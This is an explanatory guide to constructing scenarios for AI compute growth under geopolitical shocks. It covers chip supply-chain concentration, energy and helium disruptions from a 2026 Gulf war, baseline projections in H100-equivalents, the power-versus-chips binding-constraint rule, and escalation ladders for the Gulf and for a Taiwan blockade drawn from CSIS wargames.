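# Scenarios for AI development under geopolitical escalation, energy price shocks and breaks in chip supply

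## What these scenarios are and how a conflict can reach AI development

Scenarios for AI development under geopolitical escalation describe in detail how a war, a blockade or a trade conflict could change the supply of computing capacity, and through it the pace at which AI models improve. Governments, AI developers and investors use them to estimate how much later new data centres and new models would arrive if a war widened. They measure the delay in months or years against the timeline they already expect.

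AI depends on a long chain of physical production. Developers train and run their models on specialised chips. A few companies make nearly all of these chips, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, which both import their gas by sea. The war in the Gulf that began on 28 February 2026 disrupted those gas shipments and gave analysts a real case to study.

### Scenario, forecast and stress test

A scenario is usually defined as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on "a coherent and ...". This definition comes from *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. EFRAG, which drafts the EU's corporate reporting standards, uses almost the same words, so companies and their investors also encounter the term in this sense.

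The IPCC (2007) distinguishes forecasts, which give the outcomes considered most likely, from scenarios, which have no likelihoods attached. In September 2026, for example, Taiwan's Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute forecast shipments of 4.6 million AI servers for the year and 5.4 million for 2027, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Anyone can check each figure once the year it covers is over. A scenario in which Taiwan's ports close for three months works out what would follow from a closure without predicting one, and readers judge it by whether its steps are consistent with one another.

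The IPCC's report on emissions scenarios explains why analysts work this way. Scientists can predict a system that they understand well and have full information about, but for a poorly understood system it is better to describe several ways the future might unfold. Nobody has a good model of whether a war will spread, but engineers know to within weeks how long a wafer spends in a factory, so the analyst assumes the war and calculates what follows from it. Forecasters may still estimate how likely the war is afterwards, but they need different evidence for that.

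A stress test runs a plan, such as a budget, a chip order or a draft law, through one or more scenarios to see where it fails. Governments are the most visible users. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, sets out five futures so that policymakers can test their assumptions, and GO-Science wants departments to use them as a common baseline. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sets out four. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five, also to help find policies that hold up across several futures. Stress tests are just as useful to AI developers that reserve chips and power years ahead, and to lenders whose data-centre loans run for longer than anyone can forecast a war.

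### The chain from chip design to training run

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at every layer of AI production using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, and most steps in producing a chip score far higher. Because war affects places more than companies, the country each supplier operates in matters as much as its share.

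The chip supply chain starts with design, which is largely American. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the four biggest designers of AI chips. Akimitsu puts the share of AI accelerators held by the leading firm, Nvidia, at about 86% and finds that three firms sell 74% of the design software. A conflict can do little physical damage at this stage because designs are files, but a government can ban sales.

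To make a chip from the design, a factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern onto a wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, according to Verdict. This step has the highest possible score on the index. Chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the machine is delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, so a halt in ASML's deliveries would take a long time to affect chip supply.

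Logic fabrication, the making of the processor itself, is mainly Taiwanese. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those figures cover all contract chips. For the advanced processes that AI chips use, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, puts TSMC's share at about 90%. Fabrication takes place roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. TSMC is expanding outside Taiwan, but slowly. Of the 25 fabrication and packaging plants it was building in September 2026, 13 were in Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported.

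High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of this market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment firm Bernstein estimated from export statistics that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from this memory in the third quarter, against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion (reported in Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

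A buyer who splits orders between SK Hynix and Samsung has some protection if one of them has problems, but very little if war comes to Korea, since both companies are South Korean. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, a concentration index based on Counterpoint's data (the sum of squared market shares) fell from about 4,760 to about 3,910 when calculated by firm, but rose from about 6,680 to about 7,210 when calculated by the firms' home country.

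Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, about eight weeks before shipment. TSMC does roughly 90% of this work, which gives the step a concentration score of 8,100. Capacity has been short since 2023, and customers have taken orders that TSMC can't fill to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. TrendForce expects the shortage to ease slightly by 2027, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*.

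Server assembly looks more spread out. Business Sweden's *Taiwan’s Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm* credits Taiwan with over 90% of the world's AI servers, and TVBS News puts the Taiwanese company Foxconn at roughly 40% of the market. The 90% figure probably counts servers by company rather than by location, because these firms also have plants abroad. Vietnamese plants mostly assemble the trays that hold the processors, Thai and Malaysian plants put together higher-end systems, Mexican plants do much of the later assembly, and American plants finish the racks close to the customer. Edward Lin of the Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute expects Taiwan to remain the main production base for AI servers. A port closure in Taiwan would leave the Mexican and American plants short of parts.

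The racks go into data centres, a disproportionate number of them in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* shows that hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run data centres at the largest scale, own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Each site also needs power, and delay is a bigger obstacle there than any supplier's market share. A typical new American generator waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu. Developers can start training runs once the sites have chips and power. Chinese and American organisations dominate this last step, having released 79 and 68, respectively, of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data for 2025.

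### Five routes into the chain

A conflict can affect this chain through energy prices, physical supply, attacks on sites, trade restrictions and finance. The Gulf war has provided examples of all of these except trade restrictions.

The most familiar way a conflict can reach AI development is through energy. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), the form in which gas is shipped. By April gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70%, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). American prices stayed stable because the country's export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not buy more American gas.

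A conflict can disrupt physical supplies such as helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. The Gulf, mainly Qatar, produces about a third of the world's helium. South Korea and Taiwan import most of their helium from there, according to Pan's *What war in the Middle East means for AI*, an entrepreneur's essay for the World Economic Forum. Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other users for the remaining supply, but it had little confidence in its understanding of the helium market.

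A conflict can reach AI development through attacks on sites such as data centres. In early March 2026, drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Pan calls this the first time anyone had targeted data centres in war.

The clearest example of a trade restriction comes from December 2024. That month, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers before new American export controls closed that market, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). American chip designers were increasing their orders at the same time, and by the second half of 2025 the four largest were taking nearly everything the three memory makers could produce. The memory still went into AI chips, but American ones instead of Chinese ones. A scenario that includes a trade restriction therefore has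 to specify whose models are delayed.

A conflict would reach AI development most slowly through finance. Gulf states have reportedly invested a total of $300 billion in AI, and a long stop to their oil exports would shrink the funds they invest from. Epoch AI estimates that this investment amounts to tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide AI capital spending could soon pass $1 trillion. On those figures, losing all the Gulf money would remove a few per cent of that spending, and developers that depend on outside investors would be hit hardest. Pan worries more about insurers and lenders, who may keep charging for war risk long after a ceasefire.

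### Price rises, physical breaks and what already exists

The effect of a rise in an input's price is calculated differently from the effect of losing that input. If electricity makes up a share θ of a chip's manufacturing cost and the factory keeps using the same amount, an r per cent rise in the price of electricity raises that cost by θ × r per cent. TSMC's electricity bill for 2024 was about $3 billion, which Epoch AI puts at under 3% of revenue. Since roughly half of TSMC's revenue goes on costs, electricity makes up perhaps 6% of those costs, and a 70% rise in its price would add about 4% to them. Epoch roughly estimates that a $40,000 Nvidia processor costs about $5,000 to manufacture, so the increase would be about $200. This illustrative calculation assumes that electricity prices rise as fast as gas prices, which is usually too pessimistic.

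Nothing like this works when an input is unavailable. Akimitsu's example is gallium. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a tenfold price would barely raise it, but a factory that needs gallium cannot produce anything without it.

The damage from a break in supply depends on how much of the input other buyers were using. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If, purely for illustration, 30% of each disappeared, the designers could in principle still meet their logic needs by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, because they need only 12% of the old supply and 70% would remain. But even if they outbid every other buyer of memory, they would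 get at most 70% of the old supply, down from over 90%, so their output would fall by a fifth or more.

The cushion in logic has limits. If TSMC stopped production altogether, about 10% of the world's advanced capacity would be left, less than the four designers used in 2025. That capacity uses other firms' processes, so the designers would have to rework their chips for it. AI's share of advanced logic is also rising as new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, already ranks that process among the biggest constraints on new computing capacity.

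An energy price shock can also turn into a break in chip supply. Gas generates 30–40% of Taiwan's electricity by Epoch AI's figures and around half by Pan's, and Pan puts the island's gas reserves at less than two weeks. Expensive gas raises TSMC's costs, but if gas shipments stopped, the government would have to ration electricity, and TSMC could no longer secure power just by paying for it. Epoch AI suspects that chip factories would be the last industrial customers to lose power. This is a guess about politics, so a scenario that relies on it should list it as an assumption.

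An energy price shock also mainly affects planned capacity rather than chips already installed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, consumes about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices, while renting for over $15,000 a year. An owner who has already paid for the chip would keep it running even if power cost three times as much. Someone deciding whether to build must also recover the price of the chips and the building, and Epoch AI thinks a 10–20% rise in total costs could be enough to stop some projects. Some of those might move to the United States, as far as sites and grid connections allow. A break in chip supply would also mainly affect new capacity, because installed chips would keep working while finished data halls waited for racks.

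Attacks can threaten both operating data centres and those under construction. The strikes on Amazon's sites interrupted services that customers were using, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale data centre for OpenAI that was still being built.

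## Set the baseline: the compute build-out without a new shock

Analysts measure a delay against a baseline, the timeline they expect if no new shock adds to those already under way. To build a baseline, they choose what to count and then work out what limits its growth.

### What to count

Analysts can measure installed chips, gigawatts of power, R&D compute or the abilities of finished models. Measures closer to chip production, such as installed chips, are easier to link to a war but reflect AI progress less directly.

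Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds are specifications on paper, and most of the estimates have a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. The estimates also count chips when designers deliver them, which can be well before anyone switches them on. Peak operations leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter greatly for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* takes these into account and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

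Gigawatts are easier for outsiders to check, because satellite images and permits reveal a site's power equipment, but they understate growth in compute because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it more than quadrupled in H100-equivalents, from 386,000 to 1.7 million. Gigawatt figures can also refer either to the chips alone or to the whole site, which draws roughly twice as much power.

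R&D compute, which developers use for training and experiments, is more closely tied to AI progress, but few developers disclose it. About half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024. The split is a business decision, so a developer that lost a tenth of its chips could protect its research by limiting customers' use, or maintain service and train smaller models. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used by the five largest developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, perhaps 40% of the world's stock of AI chips.

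The time horizon is the measure closest to what most people mean by progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Better training methods and more compute both lengthen it, so research advances can hide the effect of a chip shortage. It also responds late to a shortage, because METR can test a model only after its developer has trained it.

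H100-equivalents are the best main measure for a scenario about chip supply, with gigawatts given alongside to show how many of those chips can run.

### The path late in 2026

The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Many were slower than an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the combined capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

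Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025. The capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that figure includes the 2023 surge, so it is too high for a baseline that starts in 2026.

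For illustration, suppose the stock was 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 10 million arrived that year. If 2.5 times as many arrive in 2026, the stock reaches 40 million by the end of the year. If additions grow 2.5 times again in 2027, it passes 100 million.

Capital spending is one check on whether that second year is plausible. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion they indicated in January. TrendForce, which follows nine cloud companies, including Chinese ones, forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and over $1.5 trillion for 2027. It recently raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler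 capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* collects more cautious forecasts, in which spending rises from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030.

Epoch AI finds that the computation a dollar buys also doubles about every two and a half years, or grows roughly 1.3 times a year. On Vanguard's figures, spending grows 1.9 times in 2026, and multiplying the two rates gives about 2.5, which matches Epoch AI's growth rate for new capacity. For 2027, the same calculation gives 1.9 on Vanguard's figures and 2.1 on TrendForce's, which would put the stock at about 90 million H100-equivalents instead of 100 million. If spending then stayed flat, additions would grow only 1.3 times a year. This arithmetic is only illustrative, because it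 assumes that chips' share of spending stays constant and ignores the price of memory, which has soared. Even so, a baseline that extends growth of 2.5 times a year to 2030 assumes far more spending than these forecasters expect.

The build-out is getting harder to finance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at five hyperscalers was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep growing. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

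### Electricity, and the cases around the central projection

In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres' electricity use would roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Their average power demand would rise from about 55 to 108 gigawatts. AI-focused data centres account for a growing share of this use. Their consumption rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

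The central figure has barely changed since the IEA's 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, which also included three sensitivity cases. Each case changes one group of assumptions to show how much the result moves. In the Lift-Off case, AI spreads faster and suppliers keep up. In the High Efficiency case, better hardware and software do the same work with less electricity. In the Headwinds case, adoption is slower and bottlenecks are tighter. In 2026 the IEA judged the more aggressive near-term paths less likely, despite booming investment, because of shortages along the whole supply chain. It also thought a higher path was possible after 2030 if investment relieves those shortages and energy-intensive uses such as AI agents spread quickly.

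The central case is a safer baseline for a study of shocks than Headwinds, which already includes supply problems. An analyst who starts from Headwinds and then removes chips may subtract some of the same chips twice.

The IEA's projection does not fit easily with the compute trend. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. If the compute stock grew 2.5 times a year, its power use would grow about 2.5 ÷ 1.4, or 1.8 times, a year and would triple in under two years. The IEA projects a tripling over five years. Different definitions and the delay between a chip's delivery and its first use explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Either compute growth slows sharply before 2030 or electricity use ends up well above the IEA's central projection. Vanguard's projection of flat spending in later years points to a slowdown. A reasonable baseline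 therefore follows the compute trend through 2026, assumes slower growth in 2027 and gives a wide range for the years after that.

### How long each input takes to expand

The baseline for the next two years depends mostly on decisions companies have already made. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which is a major reason chips were scarce in 2026. Most factories they start building at the end of 2026 will open between late 2028 and late 2030.

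The memory shortage is likely to last longest. The IEA expects high-bandwidth memory to remain short until at least the end of 2027, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could continue until 2030. High-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so makers that switch production to it cut their total output. Each new generation of AI chip also carries more high-bandwidth memory.

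Advanced packaging has expanded much faster. TSMC could process 13,000–16,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. A packaging shortage can therefore ease within a year or two if the equipment arrives, unlike a shortage of factory space.

In *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) plots lead times for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a scale of up to six years. The five-year wait that American generators face for a grid connection is towards the upper end. Developers have taken the largest AI data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, so data centres are often finished before the grid can supply them.

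Many American developers want to avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects, but the IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and makers can't keep up. A site that relies on its own turbines also needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply between 15 and 27 gigawatts by 2030 and doubts that it is a faster route at scale.

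### The binding-constraint rule

A chip without power does no work, and neither does a powered hall without chips. Usable new compute is therefore the smaller of two numbers: the chips that suppliers deliver and the chips that sites can power. In symbols,

usable chips = min(C, P ÷ w)

where C is the number of chips delivered, P is the power available at new sites and w is the site power that each chip needs. A current AI chip draws about 1 kilowatt and the rest of the site roughly doubles that, so w is about 2 kilowatts and one gigawatt supports about 500,000 chips.

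A shock delays the build-out only if it hits the binding constraint or is large enough to create a new one. Suppose, for illustration, that suppliers deliver 6 million chips in a year and new sites offer 10 gigawatts, enough to run 5 million of them. Power is then the binding constraint, and the other million chips stay in storage. If a conflict removes 10% of the chips, the remaining 5.4 million still exceed what the sites can run, so the stockpile shrinks but usable compute stays the same that year. If the conflict removes 30%, only 4.2 million chips remain, so chips become the binding constraint and usable compute falls by 16%. A 10% loss of power, by contrast, cuts usable compute by 10% at once.

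The rule applies to each company separately, because one may have spare power while another has spare chips. CNAS reports that Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. When companies can't trade what they have, the world's usable compute is lower than the worldwide totals of power and chips would allow, and a shock to either input will hurt at least some companies. Renting reduces this mismatch; SpaceX, for example, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

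Owners of a site with a fixed power supply can still gain compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. A break in chip supply would stop these upgrades, so compute would grow less even where power is the limit.

### Which constraint binds

In May 2026 CNAS argued that the main limit on the build-out, which was power in 2024 and 2025, had become chip production. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at close to or above 100% from the end of that year, partly because the company postponed maintenance. Customers had booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from 4 million to 3 million because of a packaging shortage. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the bottleneck was "TSMC's wafer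 supply, not the power consumption".

By October, most complaints were about a shortage of places to put the chips. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that manufacturers were making more chips than there was room for. They expect power for American data centres through 2028 to fall about a third short of what the chips sold over that period would need. Bryant quotes them in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (2026) and cites the research firm Currence's finding that half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground. First-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline. The chairman of Delta Electronics, a Taiwanese maker of power equipment, told investors on 29 October that shortages of power and of technicians trained in high-voltage direct current were slowing American construction, as Tu reported in *Power shortages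 slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC* (2026).

Local opposition is adding to the delays. After New Mexico's regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply Project Jupiter, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which can shield a company from the costs of events outside its control. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland when a local outcry led to an environmental review, and permits are holding up a Microsoft project in Michigan. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), which collects these cases, also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that many jurisdictions around the world have imposed moratoriums on data-centre construction.

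Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. Developers announce far more capacity than they build, and a project that never had a turbine or a tenant was not really part of the supply. A baseline should count the capacity that analysts expect to open rather than everything developers have announced. Otherwise, delays that would have happened anyway will later be attributed to a war. Morgan Stanley's shortfall is also a gap between two forecasts, and it shrinks if chip sales fall short of the forecast.

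Late site openings have so far hardly reduced the hyperscalers' planned spending. In October, Microsoft lowered its expected 2026 spending from $175 billion to $170 billion, citing late deliveries of capacity by outside providers. In the same round of results, Meta raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion, and Amazon and Google left their plans unchanged.

Chip rental prices can't show whether the build-out is short of chips or power. CNAS points out that an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. This shows that working compute is scarce, but a shortage of either chips or powered sites would raise rents. Data on unused chips and data centres would be more revealing, but little is public. Chips piling up in warehouses would suggest a power shortage, while finished halls standing empty would suggest too few chips. Amazon says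 it buys servers only "a few months" before a data centre opens, so any stockpile there is probably small.

Power and finished sites look like a tighter limit on new American capacity in late 2026 than memory and advanced logic chips. The American position matters most because about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's import records. But the margin between the two limits is narrow and could reverse within months. Companies that expect to lack power also order fewer chips, as CNAS notes, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand and sets up the next chip shortage. An analyst should therefore run each scenario twice, once with power as the binding constraint and once with chips.

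### Counting the Gulf war once

By December 2026 the Gulf war was nine months old, and figures collected since February already include any effect it has had on prices, deliveries and construction. An analyst who uses such a figure as the baseline and then subtracts the whole effect of the war counts part of that effect twice.

Suppose that developers would have added 100 units of compute without the war, that the war has already reduced that by 4, and that a wider war would bring the total loss to 10. A baseline built on current data would then be 96. The correct figure for the wider war is 90, which is either the pre-war baseline minus 10 or the current baseline minus 6. Subtracting 10 from 96 counts the first 4 units twice, which gives 86 and overstates the total loss by 40%. These numbers are invented, but the mistake is easy to make when the baseline and the estimate of the war's effect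 come from different publications.

Since the baseline here includes the shocks already under way, it should start from current data, and each scenario should add only what would change. The date of each input matters because the hyperscalers' January spending plans and the 2025 surge in turbine orders came before the war, while the October spending plans came after eight months of it. The memory shortage also began before the war, so a scenario should not attribute it to the fighting. The October plans were higher than January's, but this doesn't show that the war had no effect, because higher memory prices also raise spending and the plans might have risen further in peacetime.

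The IEA's April projection is the hardest to use as a baseline. It accounts for attacks on data centres and the energy crisis, but the IEA describes the wider implications of that crisis as "still unknown". We can't subtract the war's effect without knowing how much of it the IEA included, so it is safer to keep 950 terawatt-hours as the central figure for 2030 and test scenarios against a range around it.

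## Define the levels of escalation

An analyst has to define "wider" before adding a wider war to this baseline. An escalation level is a step in a conflict, defined by acts that an outsider can observe. For example, a level could be defined as "Chinese coast guard crews board Taiwan-bound merchant ships outside the island's territorial waters", because the ships' owners would report the boardings. "Tensions rise sharply" is too vague, because two people reading the same news could disagree about whether it had happened.

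### What a level has to specify

To be checkable, a level of escalation must specify an act, a place, a duration and the other side's response. The act includes who carries it out, since a coast guard that diverts a ship does less lasting damage than a submarine that sinks it. Place matters because an attack on a tanker stops one cargo, while an attack on the terminal that fills tankers can stop many. Duration matters because fuel stocks cover short interruptions. The response matters because it can cancel the effect of the original act, for example when warships escort merchant ships through a blockade.

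Shipowners respond to danger as well as to formal orders, so it is safer to count ships than announcements. Mandt (2026) reported in *Hormuz tanker traffic grinds to a halt* that tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz halted in July 2026 after President Trump called the ceasefire with Iran "over". An analyst who counted ships would have recorded the change within a day or two.

The evidence should also come from someone outside the fighting. In November, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that three tankers under American escort had hit mines, but the Joint Maritime Information Centre, which monitors threats to shipping, said this was unconfirmed, according to Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026). If mining the strait marks a higher level, the analyst should wait for confirmation before raising the assessed level.

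### The Gulf war on two tracks

The Gulf needs separate tracks for fighting and shipping, because they have moved at different times. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Level | Fighting | Shipping through Hormuz |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No confirmed strikes for 30 days | At least 80% of pre-war traffic |
| Medium | Occasional strikes, with pauses between them | 10–80% of pre-war traffic |
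| High | Strikes on most days for a week or longer | Under 10% of pre-war traffic for a week or longer |

The war started at the high level of fighting. On 28 February 2026, joint US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran's forces then restricted traffic through the strait. *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, describes this as a defensive measure.

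On 7 April, 38 days into the war, the two sides announced a two-week ceasefire, which they extended indefinitely later that month. Fighting fell to the medium level, with frequent flare-ups. The strait reopened only under a 14-point memorandum that the United States and Iran signed on 17 June, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). The memorandum also ended an American naval blockade of Iran, offered a broad waiver of oil sanctions and gave negotiators 60 days to reach a permanent agreement. A single escalation ladder would show April as a step down, even though buyers of Gulf gas waited another ten weeks for the strait to reopen.

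The reopening lasted about three weeks. The memorandum required Iran only to use "its best efforts" to provide safe passage, and The Irish Times' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) says its vague wording left critical issues to later talks. In early July Iran struck several ships that it accused of leaving its authorised route, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump says Iran ceasefire 'over' after fighting flares* (2026).

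In earlier flare-ups, Iran hit a ship, American forces responded with limited strikes, and Iran then fired at Gulf states such as Bahrain or Kuwait. This time the United States struck on two consecutive nights, hitting 90 targets on the second, and Iran attacked Jordan, ABC News reported. Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July. The American blockade was back by 14 July, according to *With the US-Iran ceasefire technically dead, danger in the Gulf* (Eyal, 2026).

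Since then shipping has suffered more than the level of fighting would suggest. On 14 August traffic nearly stopped after attacks on two more ships, and the United States said it could keep up its blockade indefinitely, according to *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026). *Iran and Oman plan for temporary Hormuz corridor* (Ehab and Choukeir, 2026) reports that on 26 August Oman's foreign minister hoped to announce a temporary corridor through the strait soon. By mid-September Iran was dismissing talks with Washington, according to The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026).

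In late November the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the war's first weeks, and talks had stalled. An Iranian attack on Bahrain on 21 November injured two people and set fire to an industrial site. Yemen's Iran-backed Houthi movement repeatedly attacked Saudi oil and transport facilities, ABC News reported. Those attacks threaten routes that bypass the strait, because Saudi Arabia can pipe some of its oil to the Red Sea. Qatar has no such alternative for its LNG. An escalation ladder for the Gulf should therefore track attacks on bypass routes separately, since they can raise oil prices without removing any more gas from the market.

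On 24 November Euronews reported that Iran had ordered the strait closed "further day by day" while Qatar's prime minister was pressing American officials to restart talks. News of mediation is therefore weak evidence that the escalation level is about to fall. In early December Press TV described Washington's choice as either continuing its military offensives or accepting seven Iranian conditions.

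### Taiwan: the CSIS wargames

For Taiwan, analysts can borrow a ladder from 26 wargames that the Washington think tank CSIS published in July 2025. Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, sets them in 2028, when China declares an exclusion zone around Taiwan and orders all ships entering it to stop at Chinese ports for inspection. China has four escalation levels:

- Boarding: the coast guard and maritime militia seize merchant ships without opening fire.
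- Submarines and mines: China attacks shipping outside Taiwan's territorial waters by these means only.
- Offshore attacks: China openly uses missiles, aircraft and other forces against ships in the zone.
- Wider war: China also strikes Taiwan itself, American forces and potentially Japan.

The opposing side has four levels too. Taiwan either keeps its forces close to its own coast or attacks the Chinese forces that interfere with merchant ships. The United States, if it joins in, either fights only inside the exclusion zone or also strikes beyond it, including on the Chinese mainland.

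These levels can be paired in 16 ways. CSIS played 11 of the pairings and left out the most lopsided ones. In 21 games, staff kept both sides at fixed levels. In five "free-play" games, outside experts could escalate or back down. A presenter at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) mentioned only 19 fixed games, but the full report describes 21.

Each turn of a game covered one week, and the fixed games ran for 20 weeks. The staff used three linked modules to work out the results. A shipping module estimated which merchant ships would be available. Every shipping expert the team interviewed expected commercial lines to obey a Chinese notice to stay away, so cargo stopped in Japan, and ships under Taiwanese or American control carried it on to Taiwan. Taiwan had only two LNG tankers of its own. A combat module then estimated how many ships got through, and an economic module calculated how much electricity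 and industrial output their cargo would support.

The electricity calculation starts from fuel stocks. Taiwan holds enough gas for 12 days of normal use and enough coal for 45. Power stations use about 83% of the gas and 77% of the coal, so if all other users gave up their share, the stocks would last the power stations longer:

gas: 12 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 14 days

coal: 45 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 58 days

This rough calculation agrees with CSIS's "zero baseline", in which nothing reaches Taiwan. Gas runs out in week three, and electricity production falls to 73% of normal. Coal runs out in week nine, and production falls to 24%. When the oil is gone in week 21, production drops to 17%.

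Chip factories keep running for most of this time because they have priority for electricity in the model. When total electricity falls to 40% of normal, the supply to chip and electronics factories falls by 44%. When the total falls to 20%, they receive 8% of their usual power, and nearly all production stops. In a complete blockade, the end of chip production therefore depends on the coal stock and comes in about the ninth week. With an extra two weeks of fuel and a rationing plan, chip production is still at half its normal level in week 12.

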